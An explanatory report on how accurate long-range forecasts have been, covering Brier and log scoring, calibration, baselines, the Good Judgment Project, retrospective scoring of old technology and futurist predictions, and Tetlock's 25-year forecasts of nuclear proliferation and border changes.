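# How accurate are long-range forecasts? Evidence from experts, superforecasters and prediction markets

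## What is a long-range forecast, and how is its accuracy measured?

Long-range forecasting means predicting, years or decades ahead, what will happen or how likely it is. Governments use it to plan power grids and arms policy, companies to choose which technologies to develop, and charities to decide which dangers deserve money now. The practice is old, but systematic checking of the results is fairly recent, and much of the method comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave the US Weather Bureau a scoring formula that forecasting researchers still use. Psychologists and political scientists began applying similar scoring to world politics in the late 1980s, and forecasting tournaments have produced more than a million scored forecasts since 2011. Most of this evidence concerns events less than five years away, because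 a 25-year forecast can't be scored until 25 years have passed, and few people in the 1990s recorded their forecasts in a form that can be scored now.

### Horizons, questions and base rates

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. Researchers have no fixed rule for when a horizon becomes long. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, calls definitions "conveniently elastic". This report follows Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) in drawing the line at ten years, and calls horizons of one to ten years "medium-range". The labels can mislead, since the forecasts Tetlock called "long-term" in his first large study of expert judgment, published in 2005, mostly looked three to five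 years ahead.

Before a forecast can be scored, someone must *resolve* the question, or settle which way it came out, and whether they can do so depends on the wording. A question passes what Tetlock and his co-authors call the "clairvoyance test" if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a tournament that asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. The organisers defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Older forecasts often fail the test. Muehlhauser cites one from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy would count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear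 enough to score.

A scorable forecast also needs a number for the forecaster's confidence. Someone whose predictions come true half the time judged the odds well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but was far too confident if they gave each one 90%. Confidence expressed in words can be misread. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy reportedly took to mean better odds than that.

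Many forecasters begin from a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. The period matters as much as the kind of event. If something has a 1% chance of happening in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

which comes to about 10% over ten years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. People who simply add up the years arrive at 100% for the century, and people who average them arrive at 1%.

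In September 2011 the organizers of the same tournament asked forecasters whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of December. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. The 20% forecast may still have been a good one, since events with a true probability of 20% happen one time in five. A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong, so researchers score forecasters over many questions.

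### Experts, crowds and markets

A *domain expert* is someone with professional knowledge of the subject who was not selected for forecasting accuracy. Studies define experts differently. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity, a test they concede is crude. A *superforecaster* is someone researchers selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, whatever their profession.

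On a *crowd platform* such as Metaculus, many people enter probabilities for the same question and the site combines them into one figure. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of about 30%.

A combined forecast may be much more accurate than the individual forecasts that go into it, partly because of the formula used to combine them. The most successful method in the US tournament gave more weight to forecasters with a good record and less to old forecasts, then moved the result closer to 0 or 1 when the average seemed to understate what the group knew. The accuracy of a combined forecast is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust any one forecaster in the group.

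### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

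Brier added up the squared errors for both answers, "rain" and "no rain", so his scores for yes-or-no questions run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as scores that count only one answer. The papers on the US tournament use the same method. A reader who compares scores across studies without checking the scale can be off by a factor of two.

Brier was worried about gaming. Weather forecasters who knew how their office would mark them could "hedge", reporting whatever would earn a good mark and keeping their real opinion to themselves. Squaring the error removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The score to expect is then

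q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Some sensible-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believed 10% would do best to say 0%.

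The *log score*, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better, though Gneiting and Raftery leave out the minus sign, so in their paper higher is better. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. Someone who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6 on that question. At 99.9% the Brier score barely rises, to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.9, and at 100% the log score is infinite. The choice between them therefore matters most for very small probabilities.

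### A good score without any skill

Take ten questions, of which one comes true, and four ways of answering them.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0% on every question | 0.10 | infinite |
| 10% on every question | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 40% on the event that happens, 5% on the other nine | 0.038 | 0.14 |

The forecaster who always says 10% has an error of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on the other nine, so the average squared error is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09. The forecaster who always says 0% has an error of 1 on one question and 0 on the other nine, which gives 1/10 = 0.10. In the last row, the errors are 0.6 on one question and 0.05 on the other nine, which gives (0.36 + 9 × 0.0025)/10, or about 0.038.

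The forecaster who scored 0.10 said "nothing will happen" ten times, although that score looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecaster who scored 0.09 knew how common such events are but not which one was coming. Only the last forecaster knew anything about the individual questions, yet the three Brier scores are within about 0.06 of each other.

The problem gets worse as events get rarer. If one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecaster who scores 0.038 has done worse than that. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of weather scientists, notes in its guide to checking forecasts that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill. Many of the long-range questions people care about most concern rare events.

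### Calibration and discrimination

A single average also hides what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about 20% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that do not. (Some papers call this "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

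A forecaster can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Brier's table of 85 rain forecasts shows discrimination with poor calibration. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and rain became steadily more frequent in each higher band. But when they gave it a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their highest probabilities were much too high. A user who knows this record can easily correct for it by reading "90%" as "50%". A user cannot make a similar correction for a forecaster who is calibrated but cannot discriminate. The person in the example above who says 10% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which event to prepare for.

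The Brier score splits exactly into these parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let f be the probability stated in a group, n the number of forecasts in it, g the share of its events that happened, and b the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ n(f − g)² − (1/N) × Σ n(g − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is calibration error, which should be small, and the second is discrimination, which should be large. The third depends only on the questions, and in the ten-question example it equals 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for every forecaster. The forecaster who always says 10% has no calibration error and no discrimination, so scores 0.09. Always saying 0% adds a calibration error of 0.01. The forecaster who said 40% and 5% completely separated the one event from the other nine, so discrimination reaches its maximum of 0.09 and cancels the third term.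 The remaining 0.038 is all calibration error, because the one event at 40% happened and none of the nine at 5% did.

That last verdict is technically correct but useless in practice, because a group containing one question can only come out at 0% or 100%. A 40% forecast of a single event can therefore never look calibrated. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, preferably on unrelated topics, and long-range forecasting has always had too few.

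### Simple baselines

Since a raw score means little alone, researchers compare it with the score of a *simple baseline*, a mechanical forecast that anyone could have made. Common ones are that nothing will change, that events will happen at their base rate, or that the existing trend will continue. With the Brier score, the comparison usually takes this form:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

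A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below 0. In the example, the informed forecaster has a skill of about 0.57 against the base rate, and the one who always says 0% has a skill of −0.11.

A skill score depends heavily on which baseline the researcher picks. The person who always says 0% has a skill of 0.6 when measured against equal odds, which means a forecast of 50% on every question. Equal odds is easy to beat when most of the events in question do not happen, and a claim that forecasters "beat chance" may mean only that they beat this baseline.

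The fairest baseline is one that people could have used at the time. The 10% in the example comes from hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that exactly one event in ten would happen. Brier thought this problem was minor for rain, where past records give a decent estimate. In his set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.44, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The problem is more serious for events that have never happened, where reasonable people can disagree about the base rate.

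Gneiting and Raftery note that two sets of forecasts are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations; otherwise the better score may just reflect easier questions. For the same reason, if researchers use one set of questions about next year and a different set about the next decade, they cannot simply attribute the difference in average scores to the longer horizon.

For any record of forecasts, we should ask whether the forecasters beat a simple baseline (and which one), whether their probabilities were calibrated, and at what horizon the study showed each result.

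### The Good Judgment Project

The most often cited forecasting record comes from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for several hundred questions about elections, wars, treaties and markets. The Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran with thousands of volunteers, won every year. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests.

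The project was both a competition and an experiment. In the first year it randomly assigned 2,246 people to twelve conditions, each combining one of three training options (probability, scenario thinking or none) with one of four ways of working (alone, alone but seeing others' forecasts, in a team or in a prediction market). At the end of the year the project took the five best performers from each condition, 60 people in all, which it described as the top 2%, and put them into five teams of twelve. It called them superforecasters and repeated the selection each year.

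In the second year, these people as a group beat every other condition by a wide margin, instead of slipping back toward the average as they should have if their first-year results had been luck. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts the share who kept their status from one year to the next at roughly 70%, so some individuals did drop out of the top group.

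The design does not show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent, because once selected they also got new teammates and did much more work. They made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent revision helps a score that averages over every day a question is open, but it cannot help a forecast that has to stand unchanged for ten years. Revision does not explain the whole lead, however. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters' first-week forecasts scored 0.25 on the doubled scale, while those of the other second-year groups scored between 0.38 and 0.46.

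Mellers and colleagues compared their volunteers' forecasts with a baseline that gave every possible answer equal odds. Across 199 questions, the average participant scored 0.30, clearly better than the baseline's 0.53 (slightly above 0.50 because some questions had more than two possible answers). This baseline is easy to beat, although IARPA made it a somewhat better test by choosing questions on which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Participants were well calibrated, with some overconfidence. The worst errors came from people who were certain too early. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth.

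In the project's first two years, questions stayed open for a little over three months on average and for 418 days at most. Muehlhauser reports that most of the project's forecasts were for events one to six months ahead. The title of superforecaster is therefore evidence of unusual accuracy over these short horizons.

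## How have past forecasts of technology turned out?

Researchers study longer-range forecasts without waiting for new results by checking old forecasts whose dates have passed. They usually report a *hit rate*, the share of forecasts that scorers judged correct. Published hit rates for technology forecasts range from 3% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in scoring.

Muehlhauser reviewed these studies in 2019 for the grant-making foundation where he worked, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He ended up listing reasons why it is "difficult to learn much of value" from the record.

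### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to resolve. In 1964 a group of forecasters expected a "central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the growth of the internet made this forecast true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

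A precise forecast can also be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. In 1980 forecasters expected 400 cities to have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who tried to check this found two sources, but neither gave figures for 2000, so they had to guess in part. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, also had to assess forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

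Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities and at best wrote "possibly" or "likely", so nobody can test their calibration. It is also hard to judge how difficult the forecasts were, because few of the old exercises left material for a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a straight-line continuation of the trend.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to care about accuracy, since as far as he could tell the organizers of even the most prominent exercises never checked the results. Because nobody assigned forecasting methods to questions at random, a method with a good record may have been used on easier questions.

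His list leaves out survivorship bias. People remember the forecasts that came true, and forecasters encourage this. Dan Luu, a technology blogger who scored a set of futurists in 2022, describes how a forecaster can make 500 predictions, wait for 20 to come true, and use those 20 to sell the next batch. To study forecasts fairly, researchers have to choose forecasters for some reason other than their successes and then score everything they predicted.

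### Did it happen on time?

The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology has run two studies of whether forecast events happened when predicted. In both, a forecast was a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

In 2013, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published a study of about 300 technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the study's hit rate was 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and only 14% for horizons of 11 years or more. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% applies to horizons of 11 to 20 years.

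Mullins looked only at forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and included economics, population and energy as well as technology. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser had picked documents that looked careful, so the sample probably overstates the accuracy of long-range forecasting in general. The team extracted 769 forecasts and was able to determine the outcomes of 435. Of those, 152 (35%) were hits, including 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%) and 17 of the 91 economic forecasts (19%).

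The consultancy used the same rule in both studies, but it counted 14% of long-range technology forecasts as hits in one and 37% in the 2018 study. The choice of documents may explain much of the gap. In the 2018 study, 34 of the 65 forecasts from two NASA reports were hits. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, 13 of the remaining 63 were hits, or 21%.

Mullins found that accuracy did not decline as forecasts looked further ahead. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the rule for counting a hit was looser for longer forecasts, allowing an error of three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine years either way on a thirty-year one. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% of the time at thirty, so the ten-year forecasts did much better than guessing and the thirty-year forecasts barely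 did better. That estimate assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period, and Muehlhauser does not find it convincing.

The data do not support Mullins's further conclusion that every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing. Forecasts from expert judgment had 10 hits out of 61, or 16%, while random guessing would average 21% across all horizons. The statistical test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and Mullins treated any method that was not significantly worse as proven better.

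Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, with 38 hits out of 80. This is only weak evidence that trends beat experts, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study. The researchers may have been unlucky or may have chosen harder questions.

### One forecast, several verdicts

In 1978 forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. Mullins's team scored the forecast as a miss, although most people would call it decent for 12 years ahead.

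The reason, according to a note by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, is that the team read every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. That made the forecast a prediction that women's employment would first reach 55.2% in about 1990, give or take 3.6 years. It had already reached 55% in 1985, more than a year too early for the forecast to count as correct.

Whether this forecast counts as a hit depends on a few words to which the forecasters probably gave little thought. If they had written "at least 55.2%", the same outcome would have been a hit. If they had written "about 55%", it would have been a hit for a scorer who accepted an error of four percentage points. A scorer who held the original wording to the decimal place would still call it a miss.

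The rule produced odder results for other forecasts. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the team recorded a miss with an error of 13 years. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study, though it thinks scoring the same forecasts by another method could be useful.

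### Did it happen at all?

Other scorers focus less on the exact date and more on whether a technology existed by the target year. The best-known forecasts scored this way come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century, 33 years later.

In 2002 Richard Albright published eight experts' ratings of the items on this list. The experts used a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% of the items met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The experts gave top marks to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and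 rated human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

Whether 45% is good depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with a good argument based on the book's second list, which contains 25 "less likely" possibilities described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

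If Kahn and Wiener gave each item 90%, their Brier score would be

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% to everything. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which they thought each item had a chance somewhere between 65% and 90%. Even at 65% their score would be 0.29. They were overconfident either way.

Kott and Perconti, who were chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure for military technology. The 81 statements they studied, made roughly 20 to 30 years ahead, averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The statements were about the year 2020 and came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements,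 with four to ten of them marking each one. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing mark, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

Kott and Perconti used a generous rule, counting a technology as available if any developed country had put it on sale, used it even experimentally, or finished testing a working system. They also didn't penalize a forecast if the technology arrived early, whereas the Bryce studies counted an event that came too soon as a miss. On one of Kott and Perconti's two looser measures, 81% of the statements were at least half right. On the other, which is very easy for a forecast to meet, 89% pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active.

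They also had to throw out statements that were too vague and rewrite hedged ones as flat predictions, so that "X is possible if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available". Some of the remaining statements contradict each other. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on aerial gunships by 2020, while another expected none on any ground or air platform. The 0.76 is therefore an average over a mixed collection of predictions rather than any single forecaster's score.

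The study's statements about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright had found the same pattern in the 1967 list, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Because the two studies used different judges and forecasts from different decades, this difference between fields is one of the better-supported findings in the literature. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs and capabilities were already following steady trends in 1967.

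But the trends did not stay steady. Luu points out that many futurists writing around 2000 assumed computer speeds would keep growing at the old rate or faster, even though undergraduate courses already taught that this was in doubt.

### Why scorers disagree about futurists

The sharpest disagreement is about individual writers. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation where Muehlhauser worked, had commissioned the study and chose the three because they were famous for their stories rather than their foresight. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left out their fiction.

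Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the counts for forecasts with horizons of 30 years or more. His hit rate excludes ambiguous cases and near misses, but the last column below counts them as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate with them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
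| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky rates Asimov's forecasting record as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as poor. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks people are doing "fine" if they guess casually about the distant future and still get nearly half of their non-obvious predictions right. He was arguing that people should take more careful forecasts about AI seriously, so he had some reason to judge the records favourably.

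The data are also weaker than the table suggests. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions had a definite date, concerned what technology could do, and seemed difficult to the scorers. Eleven of these were correct, seven incorrect and seven ambiguous. The scorers judged difficulty with hindsight and did not always agree. Karnofsky objected when they downgraded Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth.

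Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and most of them had made predictions that were too vague or too distant to score. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, over horizons from a few years to about twenty. An associate of Kurzweil's had claimed 86% for him, citing the same list of predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for the first part of a 1997 book that looked ahead to 2020, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10% for a 1998 book, some of which covered the following seven years.

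Luu reads forecasts strictly as written and treats a near miss as a miss. He also does not score statements that could not have turned out false. One passage suggested that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Arb marked it "unambiguously right", but Luu would leave it out, since something that "may" happen may also not happen. He would also leave out predictions that a trend already under way would become somewhat more important.

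A forecaster's score also depends on how one combines the ratings of several scorers. In 2020 volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of all the votes, 12% were for "true". Luu instead averages the votes for each prediction, and finds only three predictions, or 3%, whose average rounds to "true". If one volunteer calls a prediction true and three call it false, Kurzweil gets a quarter of a hit under the first method but nothing under the second, because the average is 4, or "weakly false".

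Luu is right that adding up the votes is a poor method, especially because the volunteers chose which predictions to judge. But averaging is harsh, because a prediction counts as true only if nearly all the volunteers agree that it is. It also leaves 70 of the 105 predictions between "true" and "false".

Scoring explains only part of the gap. Luu accepts that the three science fiction writers would still do much better than his futurists under stricter rules. He blames the futurists' habit of applying one big idea, such as ever-accelerating progress, to subjects they knew only superficially. He contrasts them with people who knew their field deeply, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. That comparison is less reliable because Luu, as he admits, chose the successful forecasters from memory, and because Yegge was mostly looking only five to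 ten years ahead.

### What a hit rate can show without probabilities

The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu explains that he did this mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. His record shows good judgment about which bets to take, but this method can't be used to predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Asimov's 44% success rate may well have taken more foresight, but we can't measure how much more without a baseline or a probability from the time.

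A low hit rate does not prove that someone forecast badly, since a writer who gave each invention a 30% chance should have expected mostly misses. The old futurists were often far too confident, as the Kahn and Wiener list shows, but Karnofsky makes a fair point that this does not make their ideas about the future worthless. Specific and surprising predictions that came true 40% to 50% of the time would be valuable to anyone who knew to read "very likely" as "about even". The studies lack a good measure of how surprising the predictions were.

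Hit rates are more informative when the same judges apply the same rule to different kinds of forecast, as in the comparison between information technology and weapons. Even then, one kind may have a higher hit rate because its forecasts were easier or less specific.

A hit rate also leaves out developments that the forecasters failed to mention, so a list of 100 inventions can score well and still omit the most important one. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and one common to the field, since an army can suffer as badly from a weapon that nobody predicted as from a predicted one that never arrived.

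## How well did experts forecast world politics 5 to 25 years ahead?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting forecasts about world politics in the mid-1980s. Unlike most of the earlier technology forecasters, his participants had to give probabilities. Their forecasts for one to five years ahead became famous as proof that experts can't predict the future. He also asked a few dozen people about events up to 25 years ahead, and they did well on one topic and less well on another.

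### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock published his main results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They forecast economic growth, wars, the survival of multi-ethnic states and other outcomes, usually one, three or five years ahead. They answered questions both within and outside their own specialities.

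The experts were overconfident. Events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields and to beat the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a rule that predicted that the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and statistical models that used several past values did much better.

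Tetlock called the more accurate experts "foxes", people who drew on many ideas and doubted their own forecasts. The less accurate "hedgehogs" explained everything with one big idea. In a 2012 talk, *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock said that people who thought politics was too messy to predict well had made better long-term predictions.

Many experts made excuses for their wrong forecasts. Some said that the Soviet Union would have survived if the plotters against Gorbachev had been better organized, and others said that Canada would still break up eventually.

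These results probably understate what experts can do, because Tetlock offered no prizes or public ranking and had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions, and that overconfidence on those does not show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. For example, an economist who misjudges next year's growth may still be right about the costs of protectionism.

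### Two misreadings of the book

Many people took the book to show that experts are no better than chance. The Journal of Accountancy said the forecasts were no more accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Brexit, used it to cast doubt on experts who opposed leaving the European Union. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

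In their later paper on the 25-year forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues write that the book did not show that experts forecast no better than "dart-tossing chimps". Tetlock admits in *Superforecasting* (2015), a popular book he wrote with Gardner, that he had helped to spread the joke. He and Gardner write that his research showed the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all.

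Tetlock's book has also been misread as evidence about longer horizons. Its results stopped at five years, and Tetlock and colleagues say it "presented no data bearing directly on" whether forecasting is futile beyond that point. Yet the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, introducing a 2012 talk by Tetlock, said the book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be, "to a good approximation, impossible".

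Tetlock's summaries have varied. In 2012 he said that political analysts found it very hard to do noticeably better than chance when forecasting more than about a year ahead. In their 2015 book, Tetlock and Gardner described accuracy as "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". In a later passage, quoted by Kokotajlo, they put the decline "toward chance" at five years and say there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious".

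Most of this is consistent with the 2005 results. Accuracy can fall toward chance without reaching it, and an average over many topics can hide some that remain predictable. But evidence on ten-year forecasts was lacking partly because no one had looked for it. Tetlock had collected such forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and they had come due in 1998 and 2007.

### The questions from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock collected those forecasts as a sideline, when he had the chance, because few people expected to find any skill 25 years out. He and three colleagues analysed them after the last ones came due in 2022, and they credit Muehlhauser with prodding them to do it.

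Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group received a list of 21 candidates, which were countries except for a single entry for terrorist groups. They estimated how likely each candidate was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 the participants also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would move or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues chose candidates that an attentive newspaper reader could take seriously, and left out places like Iceland and Fiji.

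Four of the 1988 participants counted as proliferation experts because they said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons or their spread. The 1997 test was stricter, and participants were supposed to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject. Eleven claimed expertise in proliferation and nine in borders. The rest, the "non-experts", were highly educated generalists.

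Participants chose probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They were supposed to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Most finished the proliferation questions in about an hour, at roughly one forecast a minute.

Over 25 years, the answer was "yes" for 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The border changes included the division of Sudan and Russia's seizure of territory from Georgia and Ukraine.

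### The scores

The table compares the average Brier scores with those of two simple baselines: predicting no change, and predicting the true base rate for each topic and horizon, which is known only in hindsight.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
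| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across the three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts scored 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

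At five years, the proliferation experts only tied with the baselines. Just one of the 42 questions had come out as "yes" by then, so there was almost nothing to predict. At 10 and 25 years the experts clearly beat both baselines, and at 25 years their error was half that of the base rate. On borders, both experts and non-experts beat the baselines at every horizon, but only narrowly at 25 years.

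Error grew by about 0.002 for each extra year ahead on proliferation and 0.005 on borders. Part of that growth is because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder to score well on. The base-rate forecast got worse too, so comparing the forecasters with that baseline is more informative. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the baseline's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The proliferation experts kept much more of their advantage, with an error about two-thirds lower at 10 years and half lower at 25.

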